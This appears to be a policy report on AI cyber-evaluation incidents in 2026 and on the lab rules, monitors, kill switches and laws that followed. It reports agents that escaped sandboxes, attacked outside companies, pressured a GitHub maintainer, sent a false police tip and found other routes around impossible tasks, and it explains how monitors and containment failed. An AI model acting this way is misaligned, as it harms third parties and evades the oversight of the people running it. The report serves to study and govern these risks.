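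Demonstrations are an unreliable way for states to learn about each other's progress, because under MAIM proof of a large lead invites sabotage, which gives the leader a strong reason to hide it. AI Frontiers suggests that states might spread false information to make themselves look further behind. A rival that demonstrates nothing may have nothing to show or may be concealing a lead. Several alternatives require no attack on a third party. Inspections would address the problem more directly, and MAIM's proponents also want rivals to communicate and verify each other's activities. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States state publicly which actions it would not tolerate, while keeping its possible responses and intelligence sources secret.

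### Measuring what an attacker could do

Evaluators have a better case for taking risks. Cyber ranges are more realistic than capture-the-flag exercises, but ranges like AISI's still have no live defenders. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND, 2026) acknowledges that tests against defenders are much more expensive and depend on how good the defenders are. It argues that the tests are necessary anyway, because AI capabilities have outgrown simpler settings.

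Irregular similarly argues that because attackers rely on the internet, a test without internet access may underestimate how much a model would help them after release. An underestimate can also harm people who had nothing to do with the test, if a developer releases a model with weak safeguards because the test missed a dangerous skill.

However, Irregular's own incident is poor evidence for this argument. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee reach sensitive data at a medium-sized company, and the instructions gave the model internal addresses for its target. OpenAI says that Irregular intended these tests to be isolated from the internet. If so, the designers did not think they needed the connection that caused the damage.

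Evaluators have a different reason for testing models without safeguards, which is that attackers may find ways around a model's filters. But Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents, and it concludes that testing without them is safe only if the containment works. An evaluator who removes the filters and also gives the model internet access relies heavily on instructions, monitoring and the model's judgement.

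Realistic tests can also make that judgement harder. Designers fill their ranges with convincing details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence to a model that it has left the simulation, as Anthropic notes. More realistic tests therefore need a more reliable boundary around them.

### How the risk adds up over many runs

Evaluators repeat their tests, so even a small risk in each run can become a large one. Suppose that every run has the same probability *p* of an out-of-scope act, and that no run affects another. One run stays within scope with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* runs do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one out-of-scope act is therefore:

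1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Irregular reports incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and says that testing before a release typically involves thousands of simulations or more. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, 10,000 runs would have a 63% chance of at least one incident. AISI found out-of-scope acts in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. At that rate, 30 runs would have a 92% chance of at least one such act.

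| Rate used | Chance per run | Number of runs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests, upper bound | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 63% |
| Anthropic's first review | 6 in 141,006 | 10,000 | 35% |
| AISI's test, all seven models | 10 in 122 | 30 | 92% |
| AISI's test, Mythos 5 only | 9 in 43 | 30 | Over 99% |
| AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 in 35 | 30 | 58% |

AISI's average hides large differences between models, since the other five committed no out-of-scope acts in their 44 runs. These rates also count only acts that somebody found. Anthropic's first review, for example, missed the January incident.

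The runs were not independent, although the formula assumes they were. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's first review hit the same company because they used the same faulty scenario. At AISI, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents reused accounts and materials it had left behind. According to OpenAI, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions involved something another laboratory's agent had left in public.

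A shared fault makes incidents come in clusters. If one of 100 scenarios is so badly built that every run of it goes wrong, the overall rate is 1 in 100, and the formula gives a 63% chance of an incident in 100 runs. But a tester who picks one scenario at random and runs it 100 times has only a 1% chance of any incident, and if one occurs, all 100 runs go wrong. The average number of incidents is the same either way, but the formula overstates the chance of having any and doesn't show how many could occur together. Stopping after the first incident could therefore prevent 99 others. The problem is slightly different when agents reuse each other's work, as at AISI, because one bad run raises the risk in later runs.

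AISI's rate is about 800 times Irregular's upper bound, but that ratio does not measure how much more dangerous its testing was. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and set a task that some of them assessed as impossible within the rules, while Irregular meant its tests to be offline. AISI's count also includes acts such as registering accounts with outside services. Irregular has not explained exactly what it counts or how many simulations it ran. Woodward, an expert quoted by The Record, complained that "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader."

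### Substitutes for open internet access

Many tests do not need real targets. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* used two simulated networks, one for a 32-step attack on a company and one for a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance kept rising by a roughly constant amount each time the computation available during the test was multiplied by the same factor. Officials can use findings like this, and the simulations produced it without a real victim. Most of the cyber benchmarks that Anthropic runs also have no internet connection.

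If a test needs something from the internet, evaluators can provide it in several ways, each of which leaves out a different part of the real internet.

A simulated internet cannot reproduce the variety of the real one or the way it changes from day to day. Its users are scripts or role-players, so it is a weak test of whether a model could deceive an unsuspecting person. A model may also recognise the simulation and behave differently.

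A list of permitted sites lets agents reach some real services but not others. AISI needed agents to download tools, and a list could have met much of that need, but the test would then miss an attacker's ability to improvise with whatever is online. GitHub, an obvious site to permit because it hosts tools, is also where Mythos 5 put pressure on a real maintainer. Giving agents a read-only copy of the tools would be safer than giving them access to the site, but testers would learn nothing about how an agent behaves on a site where it can act.

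Tests on consenting targets involve real machines and users, as in the university test with ARTEMIS. The owner will usually forbid destructive actions and may watch the network more closely than normal, so the results may not apply to a careless company under ordinary conditions. Organisations that volunteer may also have better security than those that do not.

Under staged access, a model starts in a sealed environment and gets more access only if the earlier results justify it. The main drawback is that this takes time, and an evaluator like Irregular typically has only two or three days. A model might also behave well in the early stages and badly later. At AISI, permission given to one model carried over to a more capable successor without a fresh review, which should not happen.

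### Is live access ever indispensable?

AISI's incident can support an argument for live access. The institute says it exists to uncover such behaviour, and a sealed range has no real strangers for an agent to target.

AISI made this discovery by accident, though. It had not planned to study how agents treat strangers, and had not arranged to watch them in real time. Sealed tests can also reveal the tendency, since models made unauthorised attacks in replays and simulations too. It is less clear that these tests can measure it, because models may act differently when they believe no real people are involved.

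That doubt leaves a narrow case for live access. Live access is hardest to replace when evaluators want to learn how a model treats people it believes are real, or how it performs against defenders who do not know about the test. Even then, the people affected can often consent in advance. A company can agree to an attack without telling the staff who monitor its network, and volunteers can agree to receive deceptive messages without knowing when they will arrive. Nobody can obtain consent from the whole internet, so an evaluator who wants to give an agent unrestricted internet access should be able to explain what the test would reveal that a range or volunteers could not, and which decision depends on the result.

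## What rules do laboratories and testing bodies follow?

Before the summer of 2026, it was common practice to give hacking agents open internet access during evaluations and to switch off their misuse filters, according to AISI's disclosure of its own incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have since tightened their rules. Except where the law requires them, these rules are voluntary, and each organisation can change its own.

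In a typical test, an evaluator might check whether an unreleased model, running without its filters, can break into a simulated company network. The rules require the evaluator to justify the test, get approval for its riskier features, set out its scope in writing and check the test environment. During the run, somebody must watch the model and be able to stop it. If the model reaches a real system, somebody must tell the victim and decide what to publish.

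### Justifying the test

Tests run on OpenAI's research computers now need an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks of an activity are acceptable. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the requirement applies to every research job in which a model works as an agent.

It is less clear how demanding the requirement is. Six weeks before OpenAI described the requirement, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. An approved safety case at OpenAI may therefore be much weaker than the term implies elsewhere.

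The company also decides for itself what is acceptable. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The policy requires safeguards during development only once a model reaches the highest risk level, called Critical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, mainly covers models the company has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so it is uncertain how far either policy applied to that model.

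Anthropic's requirements for outside evaluators and the changes AISI announced after its incident mostly govern how to run a test. They do not require anyone to show that the result is worth the risk to outsiders.

### Approving internet access and missing safeguards

AISI used to give agents internet access by default on its cyber ranges, but its staff must now justify each decision to grant it. The institute is also building finer network controls into the ranges, so that staff can approve a justified request without opening the whole internet. It says it already used such controls in all its other evaluations.

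Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes practices that the company asked of every organisation testing unreleased Claude models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, these tests run with no internet access. If an evaluator needs it, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they could reliably detect and halt a run in which the model went beyond its scope. AISI's rule depends on why the access is needed, while Anthropic's depends on whether the testers can control the run, so a test could satisfy either rule and fail the other.

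OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without any live internet connection, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. The company had concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it could not rely on sandboxes alone. But the restriction applies to the research stage. Once employees start using a model internally, they can give it more internet access, and OpenAI then relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring.

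OpenAI promised in August to review how it identifies riskier evaluations by outsiders and handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It is unclear what rule, if any, the review produced.

No one has given up testing models without safeguards, but Anthropic's other requirements apply when the filters are missing. An evaluator using a model without filters must meet all of them, while a customer using a filtered model doesn't have to. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. In August it was still writing companion rules for partners with access to Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards.

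### Writing the scope and checking the environment

Anthropic requires every prompt to list the targets, the permitted actions and the parts of the network that the model may use. It also wants evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". In the July incidents, the statement that Claude had no internet access was false, and Anthropic thinks it may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real. An instruction still applies even if the tester has left a connection open by mistake.

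AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, explaining that the need for such instructions had not been clear with earlier models. But Anthropic's experiments with Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 suggest that written limits help more with some models than with others. AISI now assumes that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and wants evaluators to limit beforehand how far it could exceed them.

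Before every evaluation, Anthropic's partners must confirm that the environment is sealed. They must also have the model under test look for weaknesses in it, first by studying its setup and then by trying to escape. People supervise this closely, the environment has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. The model has instructions to stop and report if it gets out.

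This check is itself risky, since it asks a capable model to do what the evaluator is worried about. The case for it is that evaluations often involve hundreds or thousands of runs, and it is better to discover a weakness while somebody is watching for it. OpenAI likewise uses its strongest models to test its containment continually.

Anthropic and AISI now also check that the task can be solved within the rules, a simple precaution that could have helped in several of the 2026 incidents. Anthropic says agents often look for another way to finish when a target is offline or a task is impossible. AISI found that a solvable task reduces that pressure but doesn't eliminate it.

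### Watching the run

Anthropic admits that its earlier security work overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by outside partners. It watched some high-risk tests live, but generally used automated tools to review a sample of transcripts afterwards. Evaluators must now monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout a run, using a monitor that has been given the test's scope. If the model goes outside that scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the test. For its internal tests, Anthropic has built a detector that blocks out-of-scope actions before they take effect.

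OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's monitoring requirement for every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

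OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying that incident, and the next one may be different.

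AISI announced in August that it was introducing monitoring that could block out-of-scope actions during a run. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough (Infosecurity Magazine, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

### Stopping the run

In August OpenAI set a time limit for human decisions. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a problem. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The two periods could total an hour, about as long as Mythos 5's malicious package stayed online in Anthropic's incident.

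On 20 September a research model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, nobody shut the run down until about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the run had not stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

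The August rule appears to have already settled that question. Under it, the responders should have paused the run within half an hour unless they had established that the alert was false. OpenAI detected this problem quickly and had a stop condition, but its staff were unsure how to apply that condition.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for halting research jobs. Every job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks that the job still has permission before producing more output. After a stop order, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that a monitoring model can give the order itself. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it works again. This rule at first covered only research on the most advanced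 models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

An automatic stop would remove the kind of hesitation seen in September if the monitor recognises the problem. The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying research process may continue after the model stops producing output, so a halt might not end something an agent had already started. It also notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results or figures on how often it has used the system.

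Control Room covers OpenAI's research computers. Outside evaluators who reach a model through OpenAI's ordinary service depend on their own monitor and on separate arrangements for taking the model offline.

### Pausing the whole programme

After the incidents, the developers also stopped entire categories of work. Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations of unreleased models in July and announced on 31 August that they had resumed. It stopped internal cyber evaluations only briefly. It also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, for several weeks. In *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, Dey judged this response narrower than OpenAI's.

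Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI was also cautious because it thought Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. After the September breach, the company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

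These pauses gave engineers time to fix problems but did not show that the fixes were sufficient. OpenAI had used the August pause to strengthen its research environments and test them for weaknesses by attacking them, but about a month later a model found a gap in the network restrictions. Anthropic restarted external tests before finishing its own study of the incidents, and while METR's independent review was still at the planning stage. Each company declared its own pause and decided when to end it.

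Stopping evaluations also has a drawback, because nobody learns what a new model can do while its tests are on hold. OpenAI tried to limit this by moving safety and alignment work into its new, more secure environments first. A developer that pauses testing but keeps training could end up with a more capable model that it understands less well, a problem that pausing development avoids. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic has delayed its next frontier model by six weeks, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory in January.

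### Telling the people affected, and publishing

The new rules are least developed for what happens after a test harms somebody. Anthropic's August requirements require the monitor to alert a person, but they set no deadline for telling a victim. They also do not specify whether the evaluator or the developer should tell the victim, which matters because several of the 2026 incidents involved both. OpenAI promised clearer notification procedures when it announced its review of outside testing.

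The organisations' actions give some idea of a reasonable standard. AISI alerted GitHub before publishing its account, and Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected by its four incidents with Irregular. Other evaluators might not do the same.

Organisations also largely decide for themselves what to publish and when. AISI disclosed its incident a week after detecting it. In September Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process for reporting what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what to publish and when. It also released the full transcript of the attack Mythos 5 carried out through the software library, so that others could check its analysis. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI had disclosed six more incidents on 16 September and announced a new process for reporting safety problems inside the company.

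Good disclosure depends on good records. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises OpenAI's advice that developers store agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter. The advice concerns reinforcement learning, but evaluations would benefit at least as much. Otherwise, an agent with access to its own logs could edit them, or staff could change them by accident.

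### Is there a shared standard?

Most of the common guidance on evaluations concerns the quality of the results. An international network of government AI institutes has run joint exercises on testing agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Vajjala et al., 2026) describes work on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. AISI said that earlier exercises had shown how much a small change in method could alter the outcome, and that the participants wanted to refine future tests. The participants were studying harm that agents might do in ordinary use rather than harm caused by the testing itself.

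NIST AI 800-2, American guidance released as a draft in January 2026, covers automated benchmarks for language models. It explains how to choose a suitable benchmark, run it and report the results, and focuses mainly on whether those results are valid. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has also published advice on assessing dangerous capabilities. The advice it issued before the incidents is mainly about designing and interpreting such assessments. Better measurement can indirectly make a test safer, such as by catching a broken task, but an evaluator could follow such guidance closely and still attack a stranger's website.

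After the incidents, two initiatives were supposed to fill this gap. Irregular promised a white paper on containing and safely running cyber evaluations, which OpenAI said it would help share. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* reported in August that the paper was still to come, and as of early December Irregular does not appear to have published it. Irregular's earlier series, *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, covers how to judge the quality of evaluations. OpenAI also promised on 4 August to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other laboratories "in the coming weeks". It is unclear whether that meeting took place, and no common standard from it is publicly known.

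Anthropic's requirements are currently the closest thing to a shared standard for preventing harm during a test. They could spread through contracts, because an evaluator working for several developers may find it easier to use the same precautions for all of them. The requirements also appear to apply to government testers, such as AISI, when they examine an unreleased Claude model without its cyber safeguards. This may well make the tests safer, but it means a developer sets conditions for the public body that assesses it.

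### Who investigates, and on whose terms?

An outside investigator can check a company's account of an incident, but so far only with the company's permission. METR's team had six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and focused on the agents' behaviour during the week of the break-in.

Anthropic's later agreement with METR is broader. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets METR speak to employees, who may share confidential information. Any extension requires both sides to agree, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

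On 15 October Anthropic moved from one-off investigations to ongoing oversight. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture are also evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It gives them private access partly because publishing some of the evidence would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets.

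OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge of employee-level access on 12 September. In November the company signed agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented them as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies agreed to independent assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, set out the terms:

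| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR proposed; a study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
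| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives it some protection against censorship. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. Information from OpenAI employees is more tightly restricted, and Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined, though readers may not learn what the information was.

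Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of assessors, but argued that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Three former OpenAI safety researchers made a similar complaint. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that during his last week there, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. The three had recently lost their jobs at OpenAI, which may affect their view, but they had worked closely on the METR investigation.

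OpenAI has reasonable grounds for protecting secrets, and it describes these agreements as a first phase. The larger problem for a rule about hazardous tests is that, according to Mowshowitz, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An assessor with that job could review past alerts to find out, for example, how often staff actually paused a run within 30 minutes.

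## What does the law require, and who is liable for harm?

A laboratory can break its own testing rules without breaking the law. But if an AI model hacks into a stranger's computer during an evaluation, prosecutors might treat it as a crime, and the victim might sue. No court has yet decided who is responsible for such an attack, and legislators wrote the main hacking laws with human hackers in mind. Newer AI laws mostly require developers to assess and report dangers, and contain little about how to test for them safely.

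### Unauthorised access without intent

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, to obtain information. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI and Anthropic both meant their tests to be isolated, and neither company told an agent to attack a real company. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute.

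Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like an indictment containing a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". A writer for the legal site Above the Law argues that the intent requirement is no obstacle because the models were certainly trying to get into Hugging Face's systems. However, a model is not a legal person, so a court would have to attribute its purpose to the company. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that no court has considered how to determine intent when an AI program causes an intrusion.

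Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, discuss another possible basis for liability in *AI Gone Rogue*. One clause of the CFAA covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They suggest that a company could be reckless if it disabled a capable model's safeguards and left it connected to outside networks. Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must still be intentional, so the theory doesn't avoid the problem of showing intent.

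Cohen and colleagues cite two earlier cases in support. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In 2021 a court allowed a claim against Porsche to proceed over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car. In both cases the defendant had deliberately sent code to other people's machines, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents away from them. AISI's test is a little closer to the Morris case because AISI chose to give its agents access to the open internet, although it also told them which networks they could attack.

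Companies may find it harder to deny knowledge after each new incident. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first company could plausibly say it did not know its agents could attack outsiders. This is a good argument about recklessness but a weaker one about intent, because a company can know that its agents sometimes attack outsiders without knowing that one is about to enter a particular company's server.

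British law has a similar difficulty. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies only if a person intends to secure access to a program or data and knows that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers reckless damage to the working of a computer, but only if the person knows that the act is unauthorised. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) identifies a possible gap, because it is unclear whether someone who negligently or recklessly releases a dangerous system commits any offence.

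Liability may also depend on who "accesses" a computer when an agent does the work. On 4 August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had kept the AI company Perplexity's shopping assistant out of Amazon's store. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court held that Perplexity did not itself access Amazon's computers through its agent. If courts applied the same reasoning to evaluations, responsibility might move from the model's developer towards whoever gave the agent its task, such as Irregular or AISI. But the ruling was preliminary, and it concerned customers who had asked an agent to shop for them, whereas nobody asked for the attacks in 2026.

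In June 2026 the US president ordered the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order did not change what prosecutors must prove. In mid-October, Mills (2026) reported in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that there had been no criminal charges over OpenAI's incidents.

### How written scope protects human testers

A human penetration tester does much of what a criminal hacker does, and the main legal difference is permission. Before the work starts, the client signs a document that lists the authorised systems, dates and methods. This document makes the access lawful and, in a later dispute, is evidence of what the tester believed they were allowed to do.

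Permission for a test has to come from someone entitled to give it. In 2019 sheriff's deputies in Iowa arrested two employees of the security company Coalfire inside a county courthouse. The state's judicial branch had hired them to test the building's security, but the sheriff said the state could not authorise a break-in at county property. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year.

Researchers without a contract also have some protection. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy, which Bailey helped develop, against charging people for good-faith security research. The policy applies only to work designed to avoid harming anyone, and it does not prevent civil suits.

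An AI evaluation can have a written scope too, but the tester cannot authorise an attack on somebody else's computer. If agents go outside the scope, the document no longer makes their access lawful. It might still help the tester, because clear limits are evidence that nobody intended the attack. Anthropic's tests with Irregular did not have clear written limits.

### California's suit against OpenAI

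California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under laws that do not require proof of intent to hack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

One claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California says OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight. By OpenAI's own account, it did not run its software for checking models' reasoning on these evaluations, which gives the claim some support. California also objects to the unauthorised access itself. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance'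 Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint cites attacks on software repositories, websites and government databases, including OpenAI's models taking non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

The other claim is public nuisance, a wrong that affects a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK reports that California argues the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, government bodies and people online outweighs its value to society. The court would so have to decide how valuable a dangerous test is and whether a safer one could have produced the same information. If California wins, the court could order OpenAI to end the nuisance, which might mean setting conditions for its future tests.

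The state also alleges that OpenAI was not open about the problem. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. IBTimes UK notes that these were incidents OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office says it still does not know the full extent because the company has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

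California is asking each of the two OpenAI defendants to pay $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be only $400,000. A court might instead count misleading statements to customers, which could produce a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. For a company of OpenAI's size, this and the court orders probably matter more than the penalties.

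OpenAI has responded publicly but, as of early December, does not appear to have filed an answer in court. A spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Other laboratories did have incidents, but this does not address the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions.

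Four nonprofits had filed a broader case four days earlier. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask for court orders against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same law. Their examples include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and the false tip Claude sent to the Philadelphia police.

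### Negligence and the earlier warnings

A victim could also sue for negligence, but would have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused foreseeable harm. Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that this may be difficult because nobody has established what reasonable care means in testing an advanced model, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Weil also finds it unclear that OpenAI acted unreasonably in weakening its models' safeguards, given what the company knew at the time and the likely benefits of the test.

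Weil wrote this in July, before OpenAI's technical report revealed that staff had noticed agents reaching the internet in May and had decided in June not to stop the evaluation. A company usually cannot escape liability by pointing out that the employees who knew about a danger failed to tell its leaders. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. A plaintiff could use this to argue that OpenAI helped create the behaviour it should have guarded against.

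The paper that introduced ExploitGym, published on 11 May with co-authors from OpenAI, also contained a public warning. The blogger seldo points to it in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*. One model in the study captured 210 flags, but 90 did not count because it used a different weakness from the one assigned. Using the wrong weakness is much milder than attacking another company, so the paper alone would not have made the July attack foreseeable. Together with the escapes in May and the alert in June, though, it makes the attack much harder to call a surprise.

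OpenAI could reply that it fixed the known flaw before restarting its evaluations on 7 July, and that the agents then got out through a different one. The outcome of the case might depend on whether a reasonable developer would have restarted without better monitoring.

AISI had even more warning, because its agents began their unsanctioned actions on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. A negligence claim against the institute would probably still fail, since nobody has found any resulting harm. Negligence law compensates people for losses and does little about reckless tests that hurt no one. It also leaves open how to divide responsibility when a developer and an outside evaluator both fail to check a connection, as Anthropic and Irregular did, though a court could hold both liable.

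The CFAA also lets victims sue for damage or loss, but it rules out claims for negligent software design. A plaintiff would have to show an intentional violation, and would face the same difficulty as prosecutors in doing so.

Weil prefers strict liability, under which a developer would pay for the harm its agents caused even if it had been careful. Courts already apply this rule to keepers of wild animals and to some activities that remain dangerous despite reasonable care. Victims would not have to prove what a careful laboratory should have done, and developers would have a reason to choose the least dangerous test that answers their question. The main drawback is that small nonprofit evaluators, who test models largely for the public's benefit, might be unable to bear the risk or afford the insurance.

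Fear of liability could also change what companies write down. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, along with the risk assessment and the names of those who approved it, because the record can help defend against an accusation of recklessness. But an accuser can also use it to show that the company knew of the danger. OpenAI's new safety cases could likewise help either the company or its accusers.

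### Duties to test and to report

The newer AI laws apply before anyone is hurt, but they differ in whether they reach a model that a company uses only internally.

| Rule | Does it reach an unreleased, internal model? | Does it require tests? | Does it limit how tests are run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Generally not | Yes, for the most capable models | Very little |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | It requires risk assessments, but no particular test | Only through the developer's own published commitments |
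| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Only if the developer volunteers it before release | No | No general limits |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also protect the models and their infrastructure, and report serious incidents without undue delay. According to The Next Web, these duties begin only when a provider places a model on the market. OpenAI never did this with the research model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. But it was selling a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the incident, so it may have had a duty to report that model's role.

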